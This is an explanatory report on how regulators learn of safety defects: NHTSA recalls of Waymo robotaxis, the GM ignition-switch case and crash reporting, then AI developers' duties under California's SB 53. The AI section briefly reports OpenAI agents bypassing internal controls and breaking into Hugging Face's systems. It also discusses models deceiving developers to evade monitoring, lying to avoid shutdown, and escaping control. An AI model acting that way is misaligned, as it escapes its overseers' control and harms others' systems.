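Under 49 U.S.C. § 30118, a manufacturer that discovers a defect has to tell NHTSA and the vehicles' owners once it concludes, "in good faith", that safety is at stake. NHTSA can also decide for itself. It can make an initial decision after testing, inspection, investigation or research, and must tell the manufacturer immediately. The manufacturer can then argue its case. If NHTSA's final decision goes against the manufacturer, the agency orders it to notify owners and remedy the defect.

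A company can challenge that order in court. While the case continues, the U.S. Code allows NHTSA to order a provisional notice telling owners that the agency has found a safety defect and that the manufacturer disputes it. By contrast, a company that sues the CPSC under Section 6(b) is trying to stop the public from hearing about the dispute.

News reports often call a recall "voluntary", which usually means that the company decided on it before NHTSA ordered one. The company then has much the same duties as it would under an order.

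### From the decision to the owner's letter

The five-day deadline comes from a federal regulation, *49 C.F.R. Part 573*, and is decades old. International Harvester, a truck maker, asked NHTSA for 15 days instead, according to *FMVSR Interpretation* (Carter, 1971), but the rule stayed at five. A company's first report must identify the manufacturer and the vehicles and describe the defect, but the company can send other details when it has them.

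In the full report, the company estimates how many vehicles are involved and what share of them have the defect, and explains the safety risk and the planned remedy. For a defect, the report must also include a chronology of the main events that led to the decision, with a summary of warranty claims, field reports and other information, and the dates the company received them. Readers can use the chronology to see how long the company took to act, but the company writes it and so has some control over which events look important.

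NHTSA posts these reports on its website, and manufacturers have little say in the matter. In June 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reported that its cars might drive into closed freeway construction zones. Five days later, NHTSA sent Waymo a letter, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), asking it to check the details because "this information is being made available to the public". Waymo could correct mistakes, but NHTSA did not ask for its consent to publish.

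The Safety Act has no equivalent of Section 6(b)'s 15-day notice or its bar on disclosing company reports. Gentine's point about unproven suspicions partly explains the difference, since a Part 573 report follows a decision that a safety defect exists. A recall also cannot work unless owners know about it.

A defect can also be made public before a repair is ready. Waymo's construction-zone remedy was still in development when NHTSA wrote its letter, although the company had restricted freeway driving in the meantime. In another 2026 recall, of cars that might drive into standing water, NHTSA again said the final remedy was unfinished and told Waymo to amend its report to describe it.

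The company then has to notify owners. Under *49 USC 30119*, it must clearly describe the defect, evaluate the risk, and explain that the remedy is free, how to get it, and when it will be available. If the remedy is not ready, the company can send an interim letter first and another later. Dealers also need notice, because they could otherwise sell more of the defective vehicles. NHTSA (2005) wrote that it had first proposed giving manufacturers five days to notify dealers, then in 1999 proposed a reasonable time instead, on a schedule that the manufacturer would file with its defect report.

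Under *49 USC 30120*, a manufacturer can choose to repair a recalled vehicle, replace it, or refund the purchase price less an allowance for depreciation. It must also file progress reports for eight consecutive quarters and then once a year for three years, so that NHTSA can track how many of the recalled vehicles have received the remedy.

### How a company can delay

A carmaker's recall duties begin when it decides that a safety defect exists, so it can postpone them by continuing to investigate. NHTSA collects early warning reports before that point, but they do not start a recall. The CPSC's reporting rule is stricter in this respect, because a company may have to report before it has reached a conclusion.

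Waymo's first recall of 2025 shows how long the interval can be. Its cars had been hitting chains, gates and similar barriers. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) gives this chronology:

- **December 2022 to April 2024:** Seven collisions occurred that NHTSA later asked about. None caused an injury.
- **13 May 2024:** NHTSA opened an investigation. Waymo had already identified these collisions as "an area for improvement" and was working on software updates.
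- **26 December 2024:** The whole fleet had software that made such collisions much less likely. By then Waymo had told NHTSA, or would soon tell it, about nine more collisions.
- **1 May 2025:** Waymo's Safety Board decided to recall the old software, which had run on 1,212 vehicles.

Waymo decided to recall the software almost a year after NHTSA opened its investigation and four months after the last car received the fix. It said the recall was meant to fulfill "relevant regulatory reporting obligations". In the meantime, the company had been discussing with NHTSA how to evaluate the comparative risk of autonomous vehicles.

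Comparisons like this are relevant to whether a risk is unreasonable. A robotaxi that hits gates less often than human drivers may still make the roads safer overall. But a fault that the company can fix with a software update might be an unreasonable risk even if people make the same mistake more often, because there is little reason to leave it in place. Once the company has concluded that the behaviour must be fixed for safety, this debate is not a reason to delay the report.

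The main deterrent against delay is a penalty afterwards. In November 2024 NHTSA announced a $165 million civil penalty against Ford, the agency's second largest, after the one against the airbag maker Takata. NHTSA found that Ford had been too slow to recall vehicles with defective rearview cameras and had failed to give accurate and complete recall information. The case involved an estimated 620,000 vehicles, according to Automotive Dive.

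Ford agreed to pay $65 million up front. Another $55 million was deferred, and Ford had to spend the remaining $45 million on complying with the law, which is why Fortune (2024) gives the penalty as "up to" $165 million. The upfront payment alone is almost four times the most the CPSC can currently seek for a related series of violations.

The case shows that a carmaker cannot safely rely on its own view of when it had to act, because NHTSA can later review what the company knew and decide that the recall came too late. NHTSA also required Ford to analyse safety data better, share information between departments and speed up recall decisions, with an independent third party overseeing the work. Ford had to check whether every recall from the previous three years had covered enough vehicles.

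### The robotaxis that passed school buses

A software recall follows the same rules as a mechanical one, but the carmaker may be able to make the repair remotely. The public can therefore learn of the recall after the repair is complete rather than before.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers 3,067 vehicles and estimates that all of them had the defect. After stopping or slowing for a school bus, they sometimes drove on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. Waymo had designed its cars to keep out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do, so the software in a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that the car was blocking the bus and move it on.

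Waymo reported a software defect, although no part had broken or worn out. Two features that may each have looked sensible had combined to produce dangerous behaviour.

| Date in 2025 | Event | Days since the first known event |
|---|---|---|
| 22 September | A Waymo slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then passes it before the stop arm retracts | 0 |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation | 25 |
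| 30 October | A Waymo safety committee decides to release a fix ahead of the normal schedule | 38 |
| 17 November | All affected vehicles have the fix | 56 |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides to conduct a recall | 71 |
| 8 December | NHTSA receives the report | 77 |
| 10 December | The recall is public | 79 |

*Vehicle may pass a stopped school bus* (2025), a copy of NHTSA's listing, gives the date of receipt, which puts the report within the five-working-day limit. Waymo said on 5 December that it would file a recall, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models due to possibly not stopping for school buses* (2025) covered the recall on 10 December.

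Seventy-nine days is the longest reasonable measure of the delay, but it is a little unfair to Waymo. One car passing a bus does not prove a defect, and the company only later recognised the September event as the first of a series. Its engineers identified the behaviour sometime in October, so roughly six to ten weeks passed between that discovery and publication. The legal deadline applied only to the last few days of that period.

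The public learned that something was wrong before the recall, when a media report showed a Waymo driving around a stopped school bus in Atlanta, near children who were getting off. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the document that opened the investigation, NHTSA concluded from that single report and the roughly two million miles Waymo's cars were driving each week that similar incidents were highly likely to have occurred.

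NHTSA also posted some of its correspondence. On 24 November, NHTSA official Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked Waymo about a letter from the school district in Austin, Texas. The district had documented 19 violations and wanted Waymo to stop driving while students were travelling to and from school. Topka asked whether Waymo had done so or planned to.

Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the defect but said it had caused no collisions. Its Safety Board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally before deciding on the recall. It decided 15 days after the fix had reached every car, compared with four months for the gates and chains recall.

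In the construction-zone case, Waymo decided on a recall before it had a finished fix. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six of its cars drove into construction zones in Phoenix in April 2026, and seven more did so around San Francisco on 18 May. The company restricted freeway driving the next day and decided on the recall on 8 June. The three cases suggest that Waymo now reaches a determination faster, though the later problems may also have been easier to recognise as dangerous.

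### When every vehicle gets the fix

Regulators usually judge a recall by its completion rate, the share of recalled vehicles that have received the remedy. This is easier to calculate than the rate of adverse events for a medical device, because the manufacturer knows how many vehicles it has recalled.

Waymo reached 100% in both of its most recent large software recalls for which it has reported a finished update:

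| Recall | Vehicles | First update | All vehicles updated | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School buses | 3,067 | 5 November 2025 | 17 November 2025 | 100% |
| Construction zones | 3,871 | 16 June 2026 | 29 June 2026 | 100% |

It did this without sending any owner letters, because it owns all the cars. A company that sells its cars still has to notify the owners, even if it can update the software remotely. When the repair needs a mechanic, the law requires the manufacturer to provide it once someone brings the vehicle in, but some owners never do. They may have moved, bought the car second-hand, or decided that the fault was not worth a day without it. A low completion rate can therefore mean that owners did not receive the notice, or that they received it and chose not to act.

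Owner letters also go only to owners. The people most at risk from the school-bus defect were children crossing the road. Their parents and schools could learn about it only from the news, NHTSA's public records or what they saw themselves.

A high completion rate does not show that the remedy works. On 12 January 2026, eight weeks after every car had the new software, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up students. According to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the National Transportation Safety Board, the car sent a query to a remote human assistant in Michigan, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The recalled software had caused cars to move on because it classified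 them as being in the way. The assistant's wrong answer appears to be a different failure with the same result.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 Waymo vehicles to investigate whether the company's fix for school-bus violations was adequate. Most of the violations under review happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

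The construction-zone problem also seems to have continued after its remedy. That same month, California barred Waymo from the state's freeways after a series of incidents in active construction zones. The Straits Times reported in *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* that Waymo had stopped using freeways nationwide, had filed a new recall over closed freeway lanes, and was still working on the remedy.

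Neither problem would have shown up in the completion figures, because every car had received the update. In Austin, much of the evidence came from the school district, whose buses can carry cameras that film any vehicle passing an extended stop arm.

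## What happened when NHTSA collected early warnings in confidence?

Since 2003, carmakers have had to send NHTSA data on deaths, injuries, complaints and repairs before anyone has decided that a vehicle has a defect. NHTSA keeps much of this early warning data confidential. General Motors (GM) sold cars with a faulty ignition switch, and NHTSA held the evidence for years without recognising the danger. Weak analysis inside the agency seems to have been the main cause of this failure, but secrecy made it harder for outsiders to catch the mistake.

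### Why Congress asked for earlier reports

Before 2000, a carmaker that had not yet declared a defect had to send NHTSA little more than its technical service bulletins, which tell dealers how to handle known problems. NHTSA also received complaints from drivers. In 2000 it became clear that this information had not been enough to identify defects in Firestone tires on Ford Explorers. According to NHTSA's *Confidential Business Information* (2007), the rule that now governs the secrecy of early warning data, many people died before the agency opened an investigation and Firestone recalled the tires.

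Congress passed the Transportation Recall Enhancement, Accountability, and Documentation (TREAD) Act that November. It told NHTSA to write a rule requiring data that could reveal defects early. The rule applies in full to larger vehicle makers and to makers of child seats and most tires. Smaller companies have lighter duties. Every quarter, a large carmaker must report:

- **Deaths and injuries:** details of each incident that appears in a claim against the company, or in a notice blaming a possible defect. Claims over deaths abroad count too if the company sells a substantially similar vehicle in the United States.
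- **Complaints and repairs:** the numbers of consumer complaints, warranty claims and property damage claims about listed parts and systems.
- **Field reports:** the number of reports about failures from its own staff, dealers and fleet customers, with copies of most of those that did not come from dealers.
- **Production:** how many of each model it has made.

A company must count complaints whether or not they seem to involve safety, so NHTSA received a lot of data. From 2004 to 2006, about 60 makers of cars and other light vehicles reported nearly 163 million warranty claims and 9.5 million complaints, and sent more than half a million field reports. NHTSA expected to search the data for trends, but found that the vast majority of the complaint data showed none.

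### What stays confidential, and why

The current regulation, in the eCFR's *Confidential Business Information*, keeps whole classes of early warning data from the public:

| Data | Can the public get it? |
|---|---|
| Deaths and injuries | Usually, but without the last six characters of the vehicle's identification number |
| Property damage claims | Usually |
| Consumer complaints to the company | No |
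| Warranty claims | No |
| Field reports, both the numbers and the copies | No |
| Production numbers | Yes for cars and other light vehicles; no for heavy trucks, buses, motorcycles, trailers, tires and child seats |

A company can still ask NHTSA to withhold a particular report in the first two rows. A driver's complaint appears on NHTSA's website if the driver sends it to the agency, but the same complaint becomes part of a confidential total if the driver sends it to the manufacturer.

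NHTSA gave two main reasons for the confidential classes. The first was competition. GM argued that a carmaker can test a supplier's new part, but learns much more once customers have driven with it for hundreds of thousands of miles. If NHTSA published the complaints and warranty claims, rivals could learn which parts had lasted without using them in their own cars. The second was that NHTSA thought publication would make it harder to get complete information from companies.

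NHTSA also had a practical reason for using fixed classes. Without them, it expected to receive about 2,000 confidentiality requests a year, on top of the roughly 450 it already handled. It would have had to withhold the disputed data while it worked through the backlog.

The competitive argument is reasonable for a complete set of data on every model, updated each quarter. It is weaker for reports about a single dangerous part, where the public has more to gain. But under the test NHTSA applied for Exemption 4, the agency could not weigh the public's interest against competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test in *Argus Leader*, but the regulation still uses the old wording. The newer test would probably make it easier for companies to keep the data private.

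NHTSA must disclose even confidential information about a possible defect if its administrator decides that the information would help carry out the recall provisions. The company normally gets 20 working days' notice, which the administrator can shorten in the public interest. Like the CPSC's public health finding, this power is useful only if someone at the agency has recognised the danger.

### Public Citizen and the tire makers go to court

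NHTSA first adopted most of these classes in 2003. Public Citizen sued to make more of the data public, and the Rubber Manufacturers Association joined the case to argue that nearly all of it should stay secret. In March 2006 a district court held that NHTSA could make whole classes confidential but had not given the public a proper chance to comment. NHTSA then invited comments and adopted similar classes in October 2007.

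In the TREAD Act, Congress wrote that none of the early warning data "shall be disclosed pursuant to section 30167(b)" unless the Secretary of Transportation decided that disclosure would help carry out the recall provisions. The tire makers' association read this as a ban on any other disclosure, including under FOIA. NHTSA disagreed, as did the district court in July 2006 and the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit in *Public Citizen, Inc. v. Rubber Manufacturers Association* (2008).

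Section 30167(b) requires the Secretary to publish useful information about defects even if nobody has requested it. Congress stated that this duty is in addition to FOIA. The appeals court concluded that the TREAD Act limits only this duty, not disclosure in response to FOIA requests. The association objected that the court's reading made the TREAD Act's sentence pointless, because publication under section 30167(b) already depended on the same decision by the Secretary. The judges replied that the association's reading would effectively delete the words "pursuant to section 30167(b)" from the sentence. They also suggested that the sentence clarifies when the Secretary must not publish, which section 30167(b) leaves unclear.

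The judges contrasted this language with Section 6(b), which covers the "public disclosure of any information" and therefore applies to FOIA responses under *GTE Sylvania*. A statute's wording can thus determine whether the public can request a company's safety data.

Public Citizen's *Court Upholds Public Access to Crash Data* presented the ruling as a vindication, because people could now use FOIA to get data on deaths, injuries and property damage. But complaints, warranty claims and field reports stayed confidential under the 2007 rule. Some of the most specific evidence in the GM ignition switch scandal was in those field reports.

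### The General Motors ignition switch

The ignition switch could slip out of the "run" position while someone was driving, for example when the driver's knee hit the keys. The engine then shut off, and the car lost its power steering, power brakes and air bags. GM told NHTSA of a recall on 7 February 2014 and eventually recalled 8.7 million vehicles in the United States, including the Chevrolet Cobalt and Saturn Ion. By June 2015 GM's compensation fund had approved claims for 114 deaths and 229 injuries. The Regulatory Review's *Reforming Automobile Defects Investigations* puts the death toll at 124 or more.

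The Transportation Department's inspector general examined how NHTSA had missed the problem. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts to Identify and Investigate Vehicle Safety Concerns* (2015) describes several early signs that had reached GM:

- **March 2005:** A GM employee reported that a Cobalt had stalled on a highway when the employee's knee hit the key holder, and concluded that a minor impact could easily shut off the engine.
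- **June 2005:** A customer wrote to GM that her Cobalt had turned off three times while she was driving. A service manager had managed to turn the switch with his own knee. She called it "a safety/recall issue if there ever was one".
- **February 2007:** GM sent a bulletin about drivers accidentally turning the key. It did not mention that the car might stall.

So GM had been told about the fault almost nine years before the recall. These documents do not show when its engineers connected the switch to the air bags. But a Wisconsin state trooper made the connection in a February 2007 report on a fatal Cobalt crash, and GM had the report by June.

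The trooper wrote that the switch appeared to have been in the "accessory" position when the car hit some trees, which kept the air bags from deploying. The trooper had also found five complaints on NHTSA's website about Cobalt switches turning off on the road.

### What NHTSA had, and what it missed

All of these documents also reached NHTSA. GM filed the employee's report and the bulletin, the customer sent the agency a copy of her letter, and GM supplied the trooper's report in June 2007. Between 2003 and 2013, GM sent about 15,600 field reports and 2,000 death and injury reports on the models it later recalled. Many of these probably concerned other problems, but NHTSA had several good opportunities to find the defect:

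- **Early 2007:** NHTSA's own crash investigators suggested that the switch might explain the air bag failure in the crash the trooper had examined. They said they sent their report to the defects office in April, but the office said its staff did not review it.
- **Later in 2007:** Two employees in the defects office reviewed the trooper's report, and neither recorded what it said about the switch.
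- **November 2007:** A panel considered a proposal to investigate air bag failures in the Cobalt and Ion, which cited 29 crashes and four deaths. It declined, partly because its members misunderstood when the air bags should deploy. The head of enforcement, who was not on the panel, thought the problem was one "we want to jump on". The panel asked for monitoring instead, but the employee assigned to it left in 2008 and nobody took over.
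- **2010:** Staff considered reviving the proposal but dropped it because complaints seemed to be falling.
- **2012 and 2013:** GM sent 13 field reports that may have involved the switch. Staff read only one before the recall, mostly because GM had started using a file format that NHTSA's software could not process.

The DOT Office of Inspector General found wider problems with NHTSA's analysis. In 2014 one employee screened about 330 consumer complaints a day, often spending only seconds on each, and set aside about 90% of them. The staff who interpreted statistical tests told auditors they had no background in statistics. NHTSA had not established what results to expect if there were no defects, so it could not tell a real warning from chance.

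The failure in 2007 was therefore mainly one of analysis. NHTSA staff read a document that named the fault and explained how it disabled the air bags, but they didn't act on it. More reports would not obviously have helped an office already struggling with the ones it had. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, share the California report's concern about overly broad reporting requirements, and NHTSA's experience supports it.

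Poor filing made the analysis harder. GM coded the employee's 2005 report under the engine, a similar report from 2007 under electrical systems, and its bulletin under steering. It coded the crash in the trooper's report as involving none of the listed systems. NHTSA was partly to blame, because it had only 24 broad codes for vehicles with perhaps 15,000 parts and did not advise companies on how to use the codes.

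NHTSA also did little to check what companies sent. The head of its defects office said it relied on the "honor system", and officials said the agency had never used its power to inspect companies' early warning records. Staff knew that some manufacturers wrote "strange odor" in field reports to avoid the word "fire". One carmaker left out about 1,700 death and injury claims, and NHTSA took no enforcement action until the company admitted the omission in 2014. The audit did not cover whether GM had told NHTSA everything, so incomplete disclosure may have mattered more in the ignition case than the audit shows.

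It is harder to say how much damage secrecy did. *Inspector Agrees with SRS* (2015), by Safety Research & Strategies, a long-standing critic of NHTSA, listed the agency's secrecy among the causes for concern. The trooper's report gives this view some support, because someone outside the agency had combined public complaints with evidence from one wreck and found the likely cause. Other investigators might have done the same sooner with GM's field reports. Those reports are confidential, and NHTSA staff considered them the most valuable part of the early warning data. Complaint and warranty claim totals are also confidential, but NHTSA's investigators considered them of little use.

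But public data alone did not solve the problem. Anyone could read the complaints the trooper found, yet the recall came seven years later. Publishing the field reports would have given outsiders a better chance to catch NHTSA's mistake, but they would still have had to find a few important reports among thousands.

The case also gives little support to the argument that secrecy gets companies to report early. The law required companies to file this data, and some still left it out. The 1,700 missing claims may not count against secrecy, because they were of a kind the public can request. But a maker of recreational vehicles failed to file both public and confidential data for about ten years, and blamed poor internal communication and a software failure.

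The inspector general made 17 recommendations, including checking companies' data and testing whether NHTSA's statistical methods worked. Progress on older recommendations had been uneven. A follow-up audit by the DOT Office of Inspector General (2016) found that the defects office had written a training plan for its investigators but had not carried it out.

### Crash reports from automated cars

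For automated driving, NHTSA instead used its existing power to demand reports. Its Standing General Order, issued in June 2021, requires companies to report individual crashes. One aim was to increase transparency, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Orders Crash Reporting for ADAS and Automated Driving System Equipped Vehicles* (2021).

The order covers two kinds of technology. A Level 2 driver-assistance system can steer and control speed at the same time, but the driver must pay full attention. An automated driving system, at Levels 3 to 5, can do all of the driving in at least some conditions. The companies listed in the order, including carmakers, suppliers of driving software and robotaxi operators, must report a crash on a public road if either kind of system was engaged during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it.

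NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets these deadlines:

| Result of the crash | Level 2 driver assistance | Automated driving |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an air bag deployment, or a collision involving a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | 5 calendar days | 5 calendar days |
| A vehicle needs towing, but none of the above | No report | 5 calendar days |
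| Only property damage, probably above $1,000 | No report | 15th of the next month |
| Less damage, but the automated car was the only vehicle involved or hit another vehicle or an object | No report | 15th of the next month |

The reporting deadline runs from when the company receives notice of the crash, and a news story or an unproven claim counts as notice. A company cannot postpone a crash report by continuing to study a possible defect, as it can with a recall. The maximum penalty for a related series of violations is about $139 million, roughly eight times the CPSC's current limit.

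The deadlines used to be stricter. The original order required a first report of serious crashes within one day, and a 2023 amendment added a five-day report for less serious ones (Walters and Watkins, 2023, *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*). The 2025 amendment eliminated the one-day report (Mayer Brown, 2025). Some people had expected the new administration to repeal the order entirely, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*.

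Four extra days should make little difference to the search for trends, especially when early warning data can be months old. The delay could matter if a crash reveals a fault so dangerous that other cars should be taken off the road immediately.

Before the 2025 amendment, when the order was due to expire in April 2026, NHTSA had planned to propose a rule that would make the reporting requirements permanent, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving*. The 2025 version runs for three years from its issue date, until April 2028. NHTSA still treated it as the current version in a 2026 paperwork filing.

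### What companies can redact

The order makes most of each crash report public. NHTSA told companies in advance that it intended to publish the information and was not promising confidentiality, so it is hard for them to claim Exemption 4 after *Argus Leader*. NHTSA also reasoned that police reports and its own crash databases already make this kind of information widely available.

A company can request confidentiality for only three fields: the version of the automation software, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative of what happened. The last two are among the most useful for understanding a crash. Suppose a car using driver assistance hits a cyclist. If the company keeps both fields confidential, the public can still learn that the collision happened and how badly someone was hurt, but may not learn whether the car failed to brake or was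 on a road the system wasn't designed for.

To redact a narrative, the company must bracket the specific words it considers confidential and send NHTSA a request that justifies the claim. NHTSA keeps those words confidential while it considers a properly filed request. Unless someone has asked for the report under FOIA, the eCFR requires only that NHTSA decide "within a reasonable period of time", so even a weak claim can keep a narrative hidden for a while.

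This choice also makes it harder to compare companies. A company that publishes full narratives gives journalists more material for critical stories than a rival that redacts them, even if the first company's cars are safer. The public fields have also contained mistakes. NHTSA says on its crash-data page that, under earlier versions of the order, companies sometimes reported driver-assistance systems as automated driving systems, or the reverse.

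The order also leaves out dangerous behaviour that does not cause a collision. It defines a crash as a physical impact that results, or allegedly results, in damage, injury or death. Waymo linked no collisions to the software that made its cars pass stopped school buses, so those incidents did not require crash reports.

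## Who must be told today when a developer finds a dangerous capability?

In the United States, a developer that finds a dangerous capability in testing usually has no legal duty to tell anyone outside the company until it releases the model. At that point, California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments. SB 53 also requires developers to report certain incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours in an emergency, but a worrying test result does not normally count as a reportable incident.

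### What other laws require

No federal law generally requires AI developers to disclose alarming capabilities or behaviour that have not yet caused concrete harm, according to the Reuters explainer *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026). The explainer appeared two months after OpenAI said its AI agents had bypassed internal controls, reached the open internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

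Some general laws could still apply. Under securities rules, a public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. The deadline depends on when the company decides, as it does for a carmaker's recall. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal information. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can pursue a company that misrepresents the safety of its AI, for example by concealing a known danger.

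A test result may not meet any of these conditions. A developer can learn that an unreleased model could help someone make a pathogen without anyone breaking into a computer or any personal data leaking. The FTC might have a case if the company had claimed that its models could not do this, but it would have much less basis for one if the company had said nothing about the model.

### Who SB 53 covers

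The Act, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to any company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. The duties to assess and disclose catastrophic risk fall mainly on large frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A smaller company with an equally capable model would have to publish basic facts about the model, such as its intended uses, but not the results of any risk assessment.

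Smaller developers must report incidents too, but the Act's civil penalties apply only to large ones. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state attorney general can sue for it. For a company that just meets the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of its annual revenue.

"Catastrophic risk" has a narrow meaning in the Act. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

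- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A model that coaches a human through making a biological weapon can meet the definition, but one that coaches a human hacker apparently cannot, because the human is supervising the attack. A cyber finding like OpenAI's about GPT-6 Astra would therefore count mainly to the extent that the model can carry out attacks without human supervision.

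The Act also excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. A developer could conclude that its model's advice on pathogens poses no catastrophic risk because a determined reader could find the same advice in a library. That conclusion may be fair for a single fact, but it is harder to defend if the model saves the reader months of work by combining many facts and correcting mistakes.

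### What a large developer must publish

A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework covers the thresholds the company uses to decide whether a model has dangerous capabilities, the safeguards it applies, and its use of outside assessors. The company chooses the thresholds itself. But it can be fined for breaking the framework, so a promise in it to disclose certain findings would have some legal force. The company must review the framework at least once a year, and must publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

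When the developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarizes its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. The report can be part of a system card.

The Act sets no minimum level of detail for these summaries, and the company may redact some information, such as trade secrets. The company must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A vague summary could therefore be lawful if it did not mislead.

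### When an incident report is due

SB 53 recognizes four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

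The first three categories of incident in SB 53 require death, injury or a catastrophe, but the fourth, which covers deception by a model, does not require any harm. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans after rejecting tougher law* (2026) is therefore only partly right to describe the law as setting a high bar that only deaths, injuries or a catastrophe can meet. The fourth category comes closest to making a discovery about a model reportable in itself. However, it excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. If a developer tests whether its model will lie to avoid being shut down, and it does, the developer does not have to report the result as an incident.

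The Hugging Face break-in shows how a serious event can fall outside the definition. In November 2026 the law firm Baker Botts wrote that the incidents AI companies had recently disclosed had not caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. Without a death or injury, the break-in would be reportable only under the fourth category. That category covers a model deceiving its own developer, which is not the same as breaking into another company's computers. Governor Newsom seems to have seen the problem, because in September he ordered state agencies to recommend how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including hacks like this one.

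A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours of discovering that risk. An analysis for the California State Assembly counts the 15 days from the incident itself, but the enacted text counts them from discovery.

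The difference matters when a company is slow to notice what its model has done. According to OpenAI's technical report on Hugging Face, the attack took place on 11–13 July, and the company found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. Had this been a critical safety incident, a report under the Act would have been due on 4 August, 24 days after the attack began. The Act sets no deadline for investigating a suspicion, so a company that took months to connect an attack with its model would have months longer to report, as long as it had really not known sooner.

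The state's reporting form must include fields for the date of the event, a brief description, the reasons it qualifies, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. Members of the public can also submit reports, but the Office of Emergency Services is required to review only those from developers.

The Act does not require the office to warn the public. It exempts incident reports from the California Public Records Act, the state's counterpart to FOIA, because disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The office can send a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. It must also produce an annual report with anonymized and aggregated information. The first report is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions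 Code*. Few companies train models this large, so the office may have to leave out a lot of detail to keep them anonymous.

SB 53's exemption prevents a journalist from using a records request to force the release of an incident report, but it does not expressly forbid the office from discussing the incident. Section 6(b), by contrast, restricts what the CPSC itself may say.

### From a finding to a disclosure

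Suppose Halden, an invented developer with $2 billion in annual revenue, is preparing a new frontier model. If its framework makes no extra promises, SB 53 would work roughly like this:

| Date in 2027 | Event | Halden's duty under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Tests show that the model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon | None yet |
| 15 March | Outside specialists test the model and agree | None, because giving a model to evaluators does not count as deploying it |
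| 31 March | Halden's quarterly summary to the state is due | Summarize any assessment of catastrophic risk from Halden's own use of its models |
| 1 June | Halden releases the model with new safeguards | Publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results |
| 1 August | Police arrest a user who was planning an attack with the model's help | Probably none, because the attack never took place |
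| 1 September | Another user's attack kills 60 people, and Halden learns of the model's role that day | Report by 16 September, or within 24 hours if more people are in imminent danger |

The public learns of the finding three months after Halden does. If Halden decided the model was too dangerous to release, it would not have to publish anything about it.

The quarterly summary goes to the Office of Emergency Services whether or not the model is ever released, but it may not solve this problem because it covers only risks "resulting from internal use". An assessment of whether the model might escape while Halden's engineers are using it would clearly belong there. A finding that the model could help a terrorist is mostly about what would happen if outsiders got hold of it, so Halden could argue that the summary need not include it. Halden can also propose a different reasonable schedule,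 and the state must keep the summaries confidential.

An employee might tell the state sooner. SB 53 prohibits developers from retaliating against employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if those employees tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, but does not have to wait for an incident. So one of Halden's testers could lawfully take the finding to the attorney general on 2 March, although the company has no duty to report it. These reports are also exempt from public-records requests.

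### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York and Illinois have similar laws that take effect at the start of 2027. The Paypers, a financial news site, reports that New York's RAISE Act gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and that Illinois's SB 315 has requirements similar to California's and adds independent audits. The European Union (EU) regulates the most capable general-purpose models through its AI Act and a voluntary code of practice.

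| Law | Disclosure around release | Incident reports | Notable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
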